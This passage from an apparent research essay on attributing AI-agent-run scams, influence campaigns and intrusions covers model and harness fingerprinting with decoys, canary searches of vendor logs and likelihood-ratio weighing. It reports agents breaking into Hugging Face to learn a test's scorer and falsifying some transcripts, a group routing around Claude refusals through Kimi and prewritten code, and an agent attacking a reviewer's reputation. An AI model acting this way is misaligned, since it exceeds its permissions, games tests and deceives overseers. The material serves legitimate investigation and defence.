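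Asking through an ordinary form also worked better than planting an instruction for the agent to read. In a smaller test, the form obtained the true name in 14 of 15 runs, and the planted instruction in none of 30. The agents recognised the instruction as a trick.

If an agent gave no acceptable name, the researchers compared its writing with samples from known models. They split each text into fragments of two to five characters and counted them, giving more weight to fragments that were rare in other texts. They averaged these weighted counts over each session to get its fingerprint, then attributed the session to the model whose average fingerprint was most similar. The method can cover a new model once someone has collected a few samples of its writing.

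The agents ran mainly in three harnesses and were given seven kinds of task, such as stealing data or finding weaknesses. To check that the method wasn't just recognising the task, the researchers prepared it with sessions from six tasks and tested it on the seventh. They also tested it on a harness that they had left out of the preparation.

| Decoy | Evidence | Familiar conditions | Unseen task | Unseen harness |
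|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substation server | Stated name | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Substation server | Writing | 45% | 36% | 41% |
| Substation server | Both | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Desk that approves system changes | Stated name | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Desk that approves system changes | Writing | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| Desk that approves system changes | Both | 92% | 92% | 92% |

The overall accuracy of about 90% therefore comes mostly from agents naming their own models. Writing alone identified the right model in 36–54% of runs, compared with about 7% for random guessing among 15 models. This makes it a poor basis for an accusation but more useful for narrowing the list, since the right model was among the top three in 54–78% of runs.

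Pasquini and colleagues also told agents running six of the models to hide their identity. Nearly all complied, and the accuracy of identifying models by their stated names fell from 95% to 8%. Accuracy based on their writing fell only from 81% to 77%. These percentages are higher than those in the table, but the test covered fewer models and only one task, and the researchers already had samples from the same models doing that task. The agents were told to hide only their names, so the result may not hold when a deployer also disguises the writing.

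A persona account has no reason to break into a decoy server, but it has to fill in forms. A platform that suspects a group of new advertisers could ask each for a paragraph about its business, then compare the answers with samples from known models. Fraud investigators posing as victims can also question a scam account. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier tool, LLMmap, that identifies a model from an application's answers to eight set questions. In a romance scam, an investigator who asked all eight might well arouse suspicion, and the persona's instructions would also affect the answers.

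### Testing the harness

Two agents can use the same model but different harnesses, and their prose won't necessarily show the difference. Pasquini and colleagues identified harnesses by creating situations that programs handle differently.

The decoy used to identify an agent's harness posed as the control system for a group of computers after a failed update. Its log contained three passwords or keys in different formats. Some harnesses mask secrets before the model reads them, but they don't all mask the same formats. If an agent later tried to log in with a partly masked key, the masking pattern pointed to its harness.

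The decoy also waited 150 seconds before answering one request. Some harnesses cancelled the request after a fixed time, while others left it running and let the model do something else. A third test checked whether several requests from the agent arrived together or one after another.

The researchers wrote their rules after reading the source code of about twenty harnesses, before testing them on four: Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code. They identified the right harness in 92% of runs. In 44% of runs, one or more strict tests identified the harness, always correctly. Most of the other correct answers relied on weaker hints that the model could have produced by itself, such as sending requests one at a time.

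The result for Claude Code is less certain than its 96% accuracy suggests. Claude Code was the only harness that ran Claude Opus 5, so the experiment can't fully separate the harness's effect from the model's.

A platform can't easily run these tests on persona accounts, but it may still see how an agent's web client identifies itself, how it retries failed requests, and any regular timing set by its scheduler. Pasquini and colleagues cite a study by Lugoloobi and others that used the actions and timings recorded by a website to identify which of 14 models was behind a browsing agent. A platform has similar evidence, although the agents in that study were doing harmless tasks.

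### Linking sessions to one campaign

Investigators can also try to link two sets of activity without identifying the model. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who sends malicious instructions to several of a company's agents at different times. Each agent, such as one that handles customer service or one that reviews code, sees only its own part of the attack. A gateway that carries all their traffic might be able to connect the parts.

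The researchers' method gives each pair of sessions a similarity score based on two kinds of evidence. The first is structural: which tools the targeted agent used, in what order, and what it did after an error. The second is the style of the attacker's text, measured by short sequences of characters. The method also recorded timing, but the researchers gave it no weight because it added so little.

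They tested the method on 2,000 artificial sessions, mostly written by GPT-5.5. About 70% were harmless, 15% were isolated attacks and 15% belonged to 24 campaigns. The method's AUC was 0.82, meaning that a random pair of sessions from one campaign had an 82% chance of scoring higher than a random pair from two different campaigns. Tools designed to judge one session at a time scored about 0.52 on this task, where 0.5 is chance.

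The generator had assigned each attacker a writing style, so the method may have recognised styles rather than attackers. To check, Park and colleagues created new sessions in which each attacker used two styles and several attackers shared each style. They then tested whether the method could link one attacker's sessions across styles and separate attackers who shared a style.

| Evidence | AUC in the main test | AUC when attackers shared styles |
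|---|---|---|
| Structure and style together | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Structure alone | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Style alone | 0.71 | 0.27 |

An AUC of 0.27 is worse than guessing, because style now pointed to the wrong attacker more often than the right one. Scam rings that buy the same script could cause this error in practice. Park and colleagues conclude that much of their main result depended on style, and that the evidence doesn't show that an attacker can be recognised independently of style. Structure did better when attackers shared styles, but its AUC of 0.69 is still modest.

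A score with a good AUC can still produce mostly false links when true ones are rare. The 2,000 sessions formed 1,999,000 possible pairs, of which only 1,728 came from the same campaign. Two of the 20 highest-scoring pairs were correct. That is more than a hundred times better than picking pairs at random, but too unreliable for an investigator to treat the pairs as findings. Park and colleagues recommend using the score only to decide which sessions an analyst should look at first.

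### What a match is worth

Suppose investigators correctly establish that two scam networks use the same model and harness, and that 20% of unrelated operations also use this combination (an invented figure). The chance of a match is at most 100% if one deployer runs both networks, and 20% if the deployers are unrelated. The match is therefore at most five times as likely with a common deployer, so it can raise the odds of a common deployer by a factor of at most five.

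If the other evidence puts the odds of a common deployer at 1 to 50, the match raises them to 1 to 10 at most, an increase in probability from about 2% to 9%. The match gives investigators a reason to look further, but a common deployer is still unlikely.

Mistakes in identification make a match weaker evidence. Suppose the investigators are sure what the first network used, but their test detects this combination only 90% of the time when it is present and reports it 5% of the time when it isn't. The test would then report a match for 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22% of unrelated networks. The factor would fall from 5 to about 4 (90% / 22%), and the odds to about 1 to 12.

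Investigators can also overstate a match by treating the model and harness as independent evidence. If 30% of operations use the model and 25% use the harness, multiplying the two gives an estimate that 7.5% use both, for a factor of about 13 (1/0.075). But people who choose a particular harness often choose the model its documentation recommends. If 80% of the harness's users also use this model, the true share is 20% and the factor is only 5 (1/0.20).

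Nobody seems to have measured how common each model and harness is among fraud or influence operations, so a real investigator would have to guess the 20%. Pasquini and colleagues want to run many decoys on the internet to track what attackers use, but romance scammers may use different tools from hackers.

A mismatch doesn't rule out a common deployer either. One deployer can run different models for different languages, or switch to a cheaper one halfway through a campaign.

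### More specific evidence

A deployer can fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of the desired writing. Identifying a private fine-tune narrows the list of possible deployers much more than identifying a popular model does, because fewer people can use it. A private fine-tune can also be recognisable. Sun and colleagues trained two copies of the same Qwen model, one on text from Llama and one on text from Gemma, and a classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

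Investigators probably won't have the private model. *When Detection Fails* (2025), a study of AI-written social media posts, assumes that deployers will fine-tune a model to imitate the right style and won't release it. Investigators could still compare two networks' posts with each other and with posts from unrelated networks on the same subject. If the two networks' posts are unusually alike, the cause could be a shared private model or a shared brief.

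Public fine-tunes are still class evidence because anyone can download them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 public repositories of open-weight models that people had modified to change their safety behaviour.

An unusual instruction can be a more specific clue than the model that follows it. CopyCop is a network of fake news websites that spreads stories for the pro-Russian influence operation Storm-1516. For *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), Icard, Vuichard and colleagues collected 2,646 of its French articles from 84 sites. One published article still contained the model's checklist of how it had followed ten instructions. The model had to condemn President Macron and Ukraine's leadership, portray Putin favourably, avoid naming other media and leave out anyone the original article hadn't mentioned.

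Unrelated propagandists would be very unlikely to give the same ten instructions in the same order, even if they all wanted an article against Macron. Finding the checklist on a site outside the network would therefore be strong evidence of a common source, unless somebody had copied the article. Icard and colleagues found signs of leaked instructions on 50 of the 84 sites, but many of these signs were much less distinctive, such as a claim to be an expert with over 30 years of experience.

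A shared memory error can also link two networks. Suppose a romance-scam agent confuses two victims and wrongly records that one of them, Margaret, keeps bees. A month later, an account from a supposedly unrelated network asks about her bees. Because the detail is false, it probably came from the first agent's notes rather than from a source like her Facebook page. The networks may share a memory file, or one may have sold its notes to the other, so investigators should also look for a payment between them.

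Other errors may come from the model itself. If two fake trading sites claim a licence from the same non-existent regulator, investigators can ask the suspected model to write a hundred similar sites and count how often it invents that regulator. If it never does, the rate is probably below 3%, since a 3% rate would produce at least one example about 95% of the time. At a rate of 3%, a match would multiply the odds of a common source by up to 33, enough to turn odds of 1 to 50 into about 2 to 3. A lower rate could make the multiplier larger. But the common source might be a template that two separate rings bought.

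### Tests on real operations

Work on the CopyCop network is the closest thing to a field test of model identification. The security company Recorded Future (2025) had concluded that the network was probably running two uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 on its own machines. Icard and colleagues checked this with RAIDAR, a method that has a model rewrite a text and measures how much the text changes. Models usually change machine-written text less than human-written text.

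The researchers had seven models rewrite the CopyCop articles and 2,385 articles by human journalists. As expected, the two suspected models and a standard version of Llama all changed the CopyCop articles less than the human-written ones. But so did Mistral and a model based on it, though nobody had suspected either, and the difference was largest for Mistral. The result is consistent with the use of Llama but doesn't single it out.

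The comparison also doesn't account for differences in the articles themselves, and adding more models wouldn't fix that. CopyCop's articles were vaguer than the journalists' and contained about a third as many quotations, so a model might change them less no matter who wrote them. A better test would include articles on the same subjects by each suspected model. The researchers could then check whether the method can distinguish Llama's articles from Mistral's before applying it to CopyCop.

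Pasquini and colleagues put some of their decoys on the internet and recorded real attack attempts. In one attempt, a decoy identified a DeepSeek model and harness that weren't in their experiments, but the researchers don't say whether other evidence confirmed this. Park and colleagues used artificial sessions and a few controlled runs of real agent software, but no real campaigns whose attackers were known.

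None of these studies tested its method on real scam messages or on persona accounts on a social network. Such a test needs accounts whose model is known. Seized agents could provide them, because the agents' files show which model they used and the victims' phones contain the messages.

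## Asking the model vendor to search its logs

Identifying the model only shows investigators which vendors to ask, and a vendor has only part of the evidence. A romance-scam victim has the messages, their dates and the persona account's name, but doesn't know whose model wrote them. The vendor has the same conversation under a customer's account and has no reason to pick it out from the others it handled that day.

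Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that people who run scams by hand leave a similar gap. Investigators can already close it by combining platform records, payment trails and legal demands, but each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and one deployer can run many agents at once.

Vendors often learn of a case because somebody tells them. After Gambit reported the attacks on Mexican government agencies, Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved, according to Claims Journal (2026). Gambit had found the attacker's conversations with Claude, so it could tell Anthropic what to look for, which most victims can't do.

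### How Hugging Face and OpenAI matched their evidence

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of two organisations each holding half of the evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the intruder's conduct in detail. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events and knew that the intruder had got in through a malicious dataset and then collected credentials. It also recognised that the intruder was an autonomous agent system. But it didn't know which model the agents used or whether a vendor hosted it, so it couldn't tell which company to ask to search its logs.

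OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool then flagged unusual activity on 19 July around Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI's test agents could use. Nothing yet connected this activity to Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI found that its agents had been keeping files in somebody's account at another company, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among those files.

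OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that they had already been revoked (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. It had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and said so publicly on 21 July.

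None of these three links depended on recognising a model. The credentials were the best evidence, because few people could have had both. The server name alone would have been ambiguous, since an intruder who had also broken into OpenAI might have left the same trace.

The match was also partly luck, because OpenAI made the decisive call to protect Hugging Face's accounts, not to ask about the intruder. OpenAI was also an unusual vendor because it had deployed the agents itself and owned the machines they ran on, so it could examine their files. If a scammer had been the customer, OpenAI would have had only the requests sent to its model.

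Hugging Face, the victim, had better evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it. In a later summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it inferred from about 17,600 recovered actions that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

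### The canary protocol

Chocron and colleagues propose creating a match deliberately. Somebody places a canary, a distinctive signal, in text that the agent will read. The agent passes the text to its model, so the canary ends up in the vendor's log. Victims wouldn't contact vendors themselves. An authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, would do it for them in five steps:

1. The authority lists signals that would look natural in the agent's conversations or reading, and secretly picks a few at random.
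2. It places them in something the agent will read, such as a victim's next replies.
3. It notes when the agent read them.
4. It sends the signals and a short time window to each participating vendor, which searches the sessions active in that window. A session is one conversation or task.
5. The vendor ranks the sessions that contain enough of the signals. It can investigate them itself or return the list to the authority.

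A scam agent answers its victims, so the authority can contact it at any time. An agent that chooses its own contacts is harder to reach, so the authority has to leave canaries where it expects the agent to go, such as a forum thread that the agent's persona accounts read. It also has to set up an alert for when something opens them. If the authority guesses the wrong place, the canary is wasted but nobody is implicated.

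An exact-string canary is a sequence of characters, such as an invented order number, that the vendor can search for directly. The search takes little effort and is precise, but the string is easily lost. Speech-recognition software may transcribe the number incorrectly in a telephone call, and an agent in a long conversation may replace old messages with a summary that omits it.

A meaning-based canary is a property of a text, such as a caller's anger, a habit of speech or the purpose of a web page, that a trained program can still recognise after the words have changed. Many people write angrily, so one such property is not enough to identify anyone. The authority therefore plants *k* properties, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain at least *m* of them.

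The list in the test on conversations had 30 properties, and there are 142,506 ways to choose five of them. Even so, many unrelated conversations will match a chosen set by chance if three of its five properties are enough. The researchers had Claude check 500 ordinary texts for each candidate property, and discarded properties that were unusually rare or common.

Investigators may not always need to plant an exact-string canary. Chocron and colleagues point out that any passage the agent has read can serve as one if it is long enough and appears in no other session in the window. For example, a victim who told the persona about her late husband's boat has already supplied such a passage, with a timestamp.

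Even an exact match can implicate the wrong account. A worried victim might paste the whole conversation into a chatbot to ask whether it is a scam, which would put her words in a vendor's log under her own account. Hugging Face did something similar when it sent the intruder's commands to hosted models for analysis, though the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Limiting the search to a short time window helps, because the agent normally reads a message before the victim pastes it elsewhere.

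### How well canaries survive

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on conversations, web pages and cyber sessions. The conversations were synthetic, each twelve messages long and about everyday requests for help. The web pages came from a public archive. In the cyber sessions, an agent tried to solve hacking exercises, and the researchers planted canaries in the responses it received.

Exact strings worked well when nobody tried to remove them. The search recovered every reference code planted in a conversation. On web pages, visible text survived best, and each of the eight best placements reached the model more than 60% of the time, even when another language model first extracted the page's content. Filtering out identifiers also made the hacking agent less effective, reducing the share of exercises it solved from 46% to 27% with a general filter and to 9% with one that looked for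 canaries. But a deployer who rewrites all incoming text can destroy an exact string without knowing it is there, so these canaries work best with careless or well-meaning deployers.

The next table gives the results for sets of five meaning-based canaries. In general rephrasing, a model rewrites everything the agent is about to read. In targeted rewriting, the deployer also knows the full list of possible properties, though not which five the authority chose, and has the model alter any it finds.

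| | Conversations | Web pages | Cyber sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties needed for a match | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Recovered with no rewriting | 96.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Recovered after general rephrasing | 83.1% | 96.2% | 92.9% |
| Recovered after targeted rewriting | 19.2% | 93.9% | 71.4% |
| Unmarked sessions wrongly flagged | 1.5% | 10.6% | 3.6% |

Conversations were by far the most fragile, which is a problem for fraud investigators. A web page shows its purpose in its headings, menus and text, so changing one of them leaves the others, but a short message may show a property only once.

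Planting more properties helps. With nine, targeted rewriting reduced recovery from 100% to 84.7%. The rewriting also made messages about twice as long and removed more than a quarter of their names and numbers. A romance-scam agent that lost track of a victim's daughter's name or the size of her savings would probably become less convincing, although the experiment didn't test whether people believed the rewritten messages less.

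A deployer could instead refuse any conversation that seemed to have too many of the listed properties. At one setting, the deployer would have abandoned 84% of ordinary conversations, a loss few scam rings could withstand.

These results come from fairly easy conditions. A real courtship lasts for weeks and covers more subjects, so investigators have more places to put a canary, but unrelated conversations also have more chances to match. In the other two tests, the marked texts were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to recognise. The cyber false-positive rate was estimated from only 150 sessions.

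### A hundred thousand unrelated sessions

A large vendor may handle many sessions at once. If the window contains 100,000 unrelated conversations, the three-out-of-five rule, with its false-positive rate of 1.5%, would wrongly flag about 1,500 of them. A stricter rule, six out of nine, had a false-positive rate of 0.20% and would wrongly flag about 200, but it would miss the right conversation more often, since it recovered only 79.0% of them.

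Even if the strict rule's candidates include the right session, an investigator who picked one at random would have about a 1 in 200 chance of choosing it. The ranking should improve those odds, but an abuse team would still need to examine the candidates before drawing a conclusion.

The authority could plant a second set of canaries later and keep only the candidates that match both times. If the two results were independent, the rates would multiply.

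| Rule | Chance of keeping the right session | False-positive rate | Wrong candidates in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5, once | 96.4% | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| 6 of 9, once | 79.0% | 0.20% | 200 |
| 3 of 5, twice | 92.9% | 0.0225% | about 23 |
| 6 of 9, twice | 62.4% | 0.0004% | 0.4 |

The last two rows are almost certainly too optimistic. Someone who writes long, emotional messages full of digressions may have matched the first set of properties because of those habits, and will still write that way when the vendor searches for the second set. If a quarter of the strict rule's 200 wrong candidates matched again, 50 would remain instead of 0.4. Chocron and colleagues chose properties that are about equally common, but they acknowledge that this doesn't determine how often the properties occur together.

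The two sets may overlap, since two random draws of nine from the same 30 properties share an average of 2.7. The authority can avoid this by drawing the second set from the 21 properties it hasn't used, but people's writing habits could still make a session match both sets. A vendor could measure how often this happens by searching its ordinary logs for pairs of sets that nobody had planted and counting the sessions that matched both.

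Misses are probably linked too, because a deployer's software would probably either destroy both sets or leave both intact. The true chance of keeping the right session under the strict rule is therefore likely between 62% and 79%.

Marking several victims' conversations may be more useful than marking one twice, because their matches should all lead to the same account. Suppose a ring runs 200 conversations through one account, and the authority plants the same nine properties in ten of them. About eight of those ten should match, and fewer than one of the other 190 should match by chance. But a company whose customer-service agent had 10,000 conversations in the window would collect about 20 false matches, and would rank above the ring if the vendor only counted matches. The vendor therefore has to compare each account's matches with the number expected by chance for an account of that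 size.

### When the account belongs to somebody else

A correct match identifies an account, but not necessarily the deployer. The customer may have given a false name, as in the invoice made out to a former French embassy employee. The account may also belong to a reseller with thousands of customers, in which case the reseller would have to search its own logs.

Stolen model access, also called LLMjacking, is harder to trace because the attacker uses another party's key or model server, so the account trail leads to a victim. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, since repaired, that could have let a malicious project capture the key of a developer who opened it.

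Trend Micro found stolen API keys in an operation that combined influence and fraud. For five years, a Russian speaker had run a pro-Trump Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers. From September 2025, he used Google's Gemini to write posts in the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory, run a chatbot, help with fraud and rotate the stolen keys. If those keys gave access to models, his work would have been spread across several victims' accounts, and a canary search might have returned a different innocent customer each week.

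Using a stolen key breaks the link between the account and the deployer, but the logs may still contain his prompts. A vendor that finds one stolen key can search for the same instructions under other accounts. It can also look for the moment when someone new took over, as with bought persona accounts. The key's owner can help by saying which calls were genuine.

A case from October 2026 is less clear. The security start-up Straiker reported that a group called CyberCartel had used AI agents against more than 400 financial institutions in Latin America. According to Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026), Straiker linked the group to a suspected front called Hexagon Security Labs Mexico, but the accusations still need independent corroboration. Business Today cautions that 400 is the number of targets, not of confirmed break-ins, although the headline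 of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* claims that the group stole from all 400.

Anthropic revoked what Business Today calls a "compromised credential", which suggests that the key was stolen but doesn't establish from whom. DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı* reports that a database from the group's systems contained hundreds of API keys. This shows that the group collected credentials, but not that the Claude credential was one of them. The account's payment records might lead to a member of the group if the group opened the account itself, but if it stole the key, they would lead to a victim who might know nothing about the attacks.

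The group also divided its work among vendors. Grok gathered information about targets, several Claude models planned the attacks, and another Claude model coordinated them through the coding application Cursor. When Claude refused a request, the system tried Kimi, a Chinese model, and if Kimi also refused, it used attack code written in advance. Anthropic's log might therefore contain the refusal but nothing about the attack that followed. Cursor might hold another part of the record because it has its own customers.

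Investigators would need every vendor's cooperation to reconstruct the whole operation. SBS's *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹* reports that Anthropic and others said they had blocked the group soon after receiving Straiker's report. But according to Tom's Hardware, Grok's developer was still working on it, and Straiker hadn't managed to reach Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi.

Unit 42 describes two other groups of intrusions in Latin America that relied on commercial language models, so vendors may well have had logs of those too.

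### When there is no log to search

A canary search can't find an agent whose deployer runs an open-weight model privately, as some of the 2026 influence campaigns may have done. An empty result is weak evidence about any vendor's customers, because the agent may have used a private model or another vendor, or the canary may never have reached the log.

The vendor may also have deleted the log before investigators ask for a search. Chocron and colleagues assume that vendors keep records for a limited time, and a search for meaning-based canaries also needs data that vendors would store only briefly. Many fraud victims don't realise for months that they have been deceived. If the vendor deletes conversations after 30 days, the messages about the boat will be useless by then, and investigators will need a victim who is still in contact with the persona.

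If the search succeeds, investigators still need the customer's name, payment records and login addresses. They will often need a legal demand to get these, and the vendor may be in a country that ignores it. The vendor can suspend the account sooner, but this warns the deployer, who may move to another vendor before anyone identifies him.

The protocol limits what the authority can see. The vendor rejects unauthorised requests, runs the search itself and doesn't send the authority unrelated conversations. Chocron and colleagues also want vendors to record requests and review matches before acting on them. But the vendor's staff might have to read the conversations of 200 or 1,500 innocent people to rule them out, including conversations that could be about an illness or a divorce.

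The protocol would identify a dissident as easily as a scammer. A security service could send a marked message to an anonymous critic who uses an agent to answer readers, then ask the vendor whose account received it. Vendors would have to decide which countries' police count as an authority, and they can't base that decision only on whether the request is legal in the police's own country.

### When the vendor is the suspect

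Chocron and colleagues also assume that the vendor searches honestly. The Hugging Face case shows why honesty may not be enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but decided the test could continue. On 5 July, they took Artifactory offline after finding that somebody had gained administrator control of it. The tests resumed two days later. OpenAI had much of the evidence before the break-in, but its senior responders hadn't understood what it meant.

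OpenAI later invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope, so they couldn't check how the company had handled the warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7–13 July. The investigators say it began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later.

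Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings. A LessWrong reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called for access like that of America's National Transportation Safety Board, required by law if companies won't grant it voluntarily. Such access would suit a serious accident better than an ordinary scam, because the vendor has less to hide in a scam.

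Access to the logs wouldn't solve every problem, because the agents had tampered with some of their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications, in which the command shown was not the one the agent had run. Hugging Face's server records could expose some of these, just as the records on a victim's phone could in a scam case.

### Agent identifiers and customer checks

A canary search starts only after somebody notices harm. Two other ideas would put identifying information in place beforehand. An agent identifier would accompany an agent's messages or web requests, so a platform could look up the deployer. Customer checks would require vendors to verify who opens an account, much as banks do.

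Chocron and colleagues designed their protocol so that ordinary deployers don't have to register in advance or constantly reveal who they are. That protects honest users' privacy, but when a well-meaning deployer's agent goes wrong, tracing it would be much faster with an identifier. If a company's agent started harassing customers who tried to cancel, a recipient could use the identifier in a single message to find the company, without anyone searching 100,000 sessions.

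Identifiers would do little about persona accounts. A deployer whose agent poses as a widowed engineer won't label it as an agent, and a platform can't enforce labeling unless it can already tell agents from people. Deployers could also steal a legitimate agent's identifier, just as they steal keys.

| Method | What it adds | Main weakness in fraud and influence cases |
|---|---|---|
| Canary search | A link from a conversation to a vendor's account | Needs a surviving log and produces false matches |
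| Agent identifier | The deployer's identity, available at once | A dishonest deployer leaves it out or steals one |
| Customer checks | A verified name behind the account | Stolen keys, and people paid to open accounts |
| Watermark in the model's text | Evidence of which model wrote it | The same for every customer, so it can't single out an account |

Customer checks would be most useful when combined with a canary search, because a match would lead to a verified name rather than an invented email address. Rings would respond by paying people to open accounts for them, much as they recruit mules, but the police could at least find and question those people.

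OpenAI already checks some customers through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which security teams apply to join. OpenAI (2026) says it admitted Hugging Face after the break-in. A vendor can reasonably keep its most powerful hacking tools for vetted customers, but it can't do the same with the ability to write a friendly message in good English. To reach scammers and propagandists, the checks would have to cover ordinary accounts, and resellers would have to carry them out too.

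## Weighing the evidence and naming someone, or no one

An investigation may end with a dozen traces that point to different suspects. Server records might lead to a marketing firm, the language to Russia and the apparent motive to a rival politician. Before combining them, an investigator has to ask how well each trace separates one explanation from another, because a trace that fits the leading suspect may fit the others just as well.

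### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is the probability of finding a piece of evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if a rival explanation is true. To update the odds between the two explanations, an investigator multiplies them by this ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. In the example of two scam networks with the same model and harness, the match had a ratio of at most 5.

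The ratio always compares two explanations, so the strength of the evidence depends on the pair. A prompt in fluent Russian counts heavily against a suspect who speaks only Portuguese, but it doesn't help distinguish a Russian ministry from a Russian scam ring.

### An invented case with three explanations

Suppose agents run 300 persona accounts that pose as local residents and attack a planned copper mine. Investigators consider three explanations:

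- A foreign state ordered the campaign, directly or through a contractor.
- A commercial contractor ran it for a private client, such as a competing mining company.
- Nobody ordered it, because an experiment or a faulty agent got out of hand.

From past cases, they estimate that out of 100 such networks, a state would be behind 10, a private client would be behind 60, and nobody would have ordered the other 30.

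They first notice that the posts repeat the arguments of a foreign state's news agency. They put the chance of this at 90% if that state ordered the campaign, and at 30% if a private client did, since a private client could also use the agency's articles, which are free and hostile to the mine. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds that a state rather than a private client ordered the campaign rise from 1:6 to 1:2.

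Next, a linguist finds literal translations of idioms from that state's language. The investigators put the chance of this at 60% if a state is responsible and 20% under either alternative. The ratio is again 3, which would raise the odds to 3 to 2 and make the state the leading suspect. The investigators would also seem to have the two independent kinds of evidence that Smith and colleagues' rule requires.

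But the news agency's English articles contain the same idioms. The agents had been summarising those articles, so both clues have the same cause. The investigators should therefore have estimated how likely the idioms were *given that the agents copied the agency*. That probability is perhaps 90% whoever deployed the agents, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 2.

Finally, a former employee of a political marketing firm leaks an invoice for "300 profiles, mine campaign" that doesn't name the client. The investigators think they would find one like it in 40% of cases with a private client but only 20% of cases with a state client, because states more often pay through intermediaries. This halves the odds that the client is a state, to 1 to 4.

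| | Foreign state | Private client | Nobody ordered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Chance that the posts repeat the agency's arguments | 90% | 30% | 15% |
| Estimate after this clue | 29% | 57% | 14% |
| Estimate if the idioms counted as separate evidence | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| Chance of finding the invoice | 20% | 40% | 2% |
| Final estimate, without the idioms | 20% | 79% | 1% |

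The investigators update the estimate for each explanation by multiplying it by the chance of seeing the clue if that explanation were true, then dividing by the total for all three. After the first clue, the state's share is 9 / (9 + 18 + 4.5), or 29%. If they had counted the idioms separately, the state's final share would have been 43% instead of 20%.

Analysts can test for a shared cause by excluding every post that draws on the agency. If the idioms still appear in the remaining posts, or appear in the agents' instructions, they are worth counting.

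The result also depends on the starting estimate, which is partly a guess. If the investigators had started with 30% for a state, 40% for a private client and 30% for nobody, the state would have finished at 52%. In either version, the invoice makes it very unlikely that nobody ordered the campaign, so the investigators can be fairly sure about the marketing firm but shouldn't name a sponsor.

Investigators rarely have measured frequencies for any of this, but using numbers is still useful because it makes them state assumptions that a colleague can then dispute. Bollinger and colleagues recommend the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method that needs no numbers and that Richards Heuer developed for intelligence analysts. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and looks especially for evidence against the explanation they favour.

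### When nobody ordered it

Suppose the investigators never see an invoice, but the hosting company tells them that the server belongs to a university laboratory whose written protocol confined the agents to a private test site. If they would find such records in 30% of cases where nobody ordered the campaign and 1% of cases where somebody did, the probability that nobody ordered this one rises from 14% to 83%.

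Investigators who know the deployer still have to explain what happened. Bollinger and colleagues argue that in such cases the question changes from "who?" to "what?", and they list four possible answers. The agent may have been misaligned, meaning that it pursued its goal in a way its deployer didn't want. Somebody else may have hijacked it. It may have been working normally in unusual conditions. Or somebody may have faked its autonomy for commercial reasons.

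| Explanation | What might have happened at the university | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The agents found few readers on the test site and looked for more elsewhere | A transcript in which they choose a public platform despite the protocol |
| Hijacking | A web page contained hidden instructions to attack the mine | The page's text appears in the transcript just before the first post |
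| Normal operation in odd conditions | A wrong setting connected the test site to a real platform | The agents stay on the test site once somebody corrects the setting |
| Staged autonomy | Staff told the agents to post publicly, then announced an escape | The order itself, or an announcement that staff drafted beforehand |

More than one of these may be true. If somebody hijacked the agents or staged their escape, that person intended the result, so the investigators also have to go back to asking who it was.

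Bollinger and colleagues describe what looks like misalignment in an agent instructed to get its code accepted, which responded to a rejection by trying to damage the reviewer's reputation. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a case closer to a model operating normally in unusual conditions. The testing company Irregular had mistakenly given an OpenAI model internet access, and the model broke into a real website with the same name as its fictional target.

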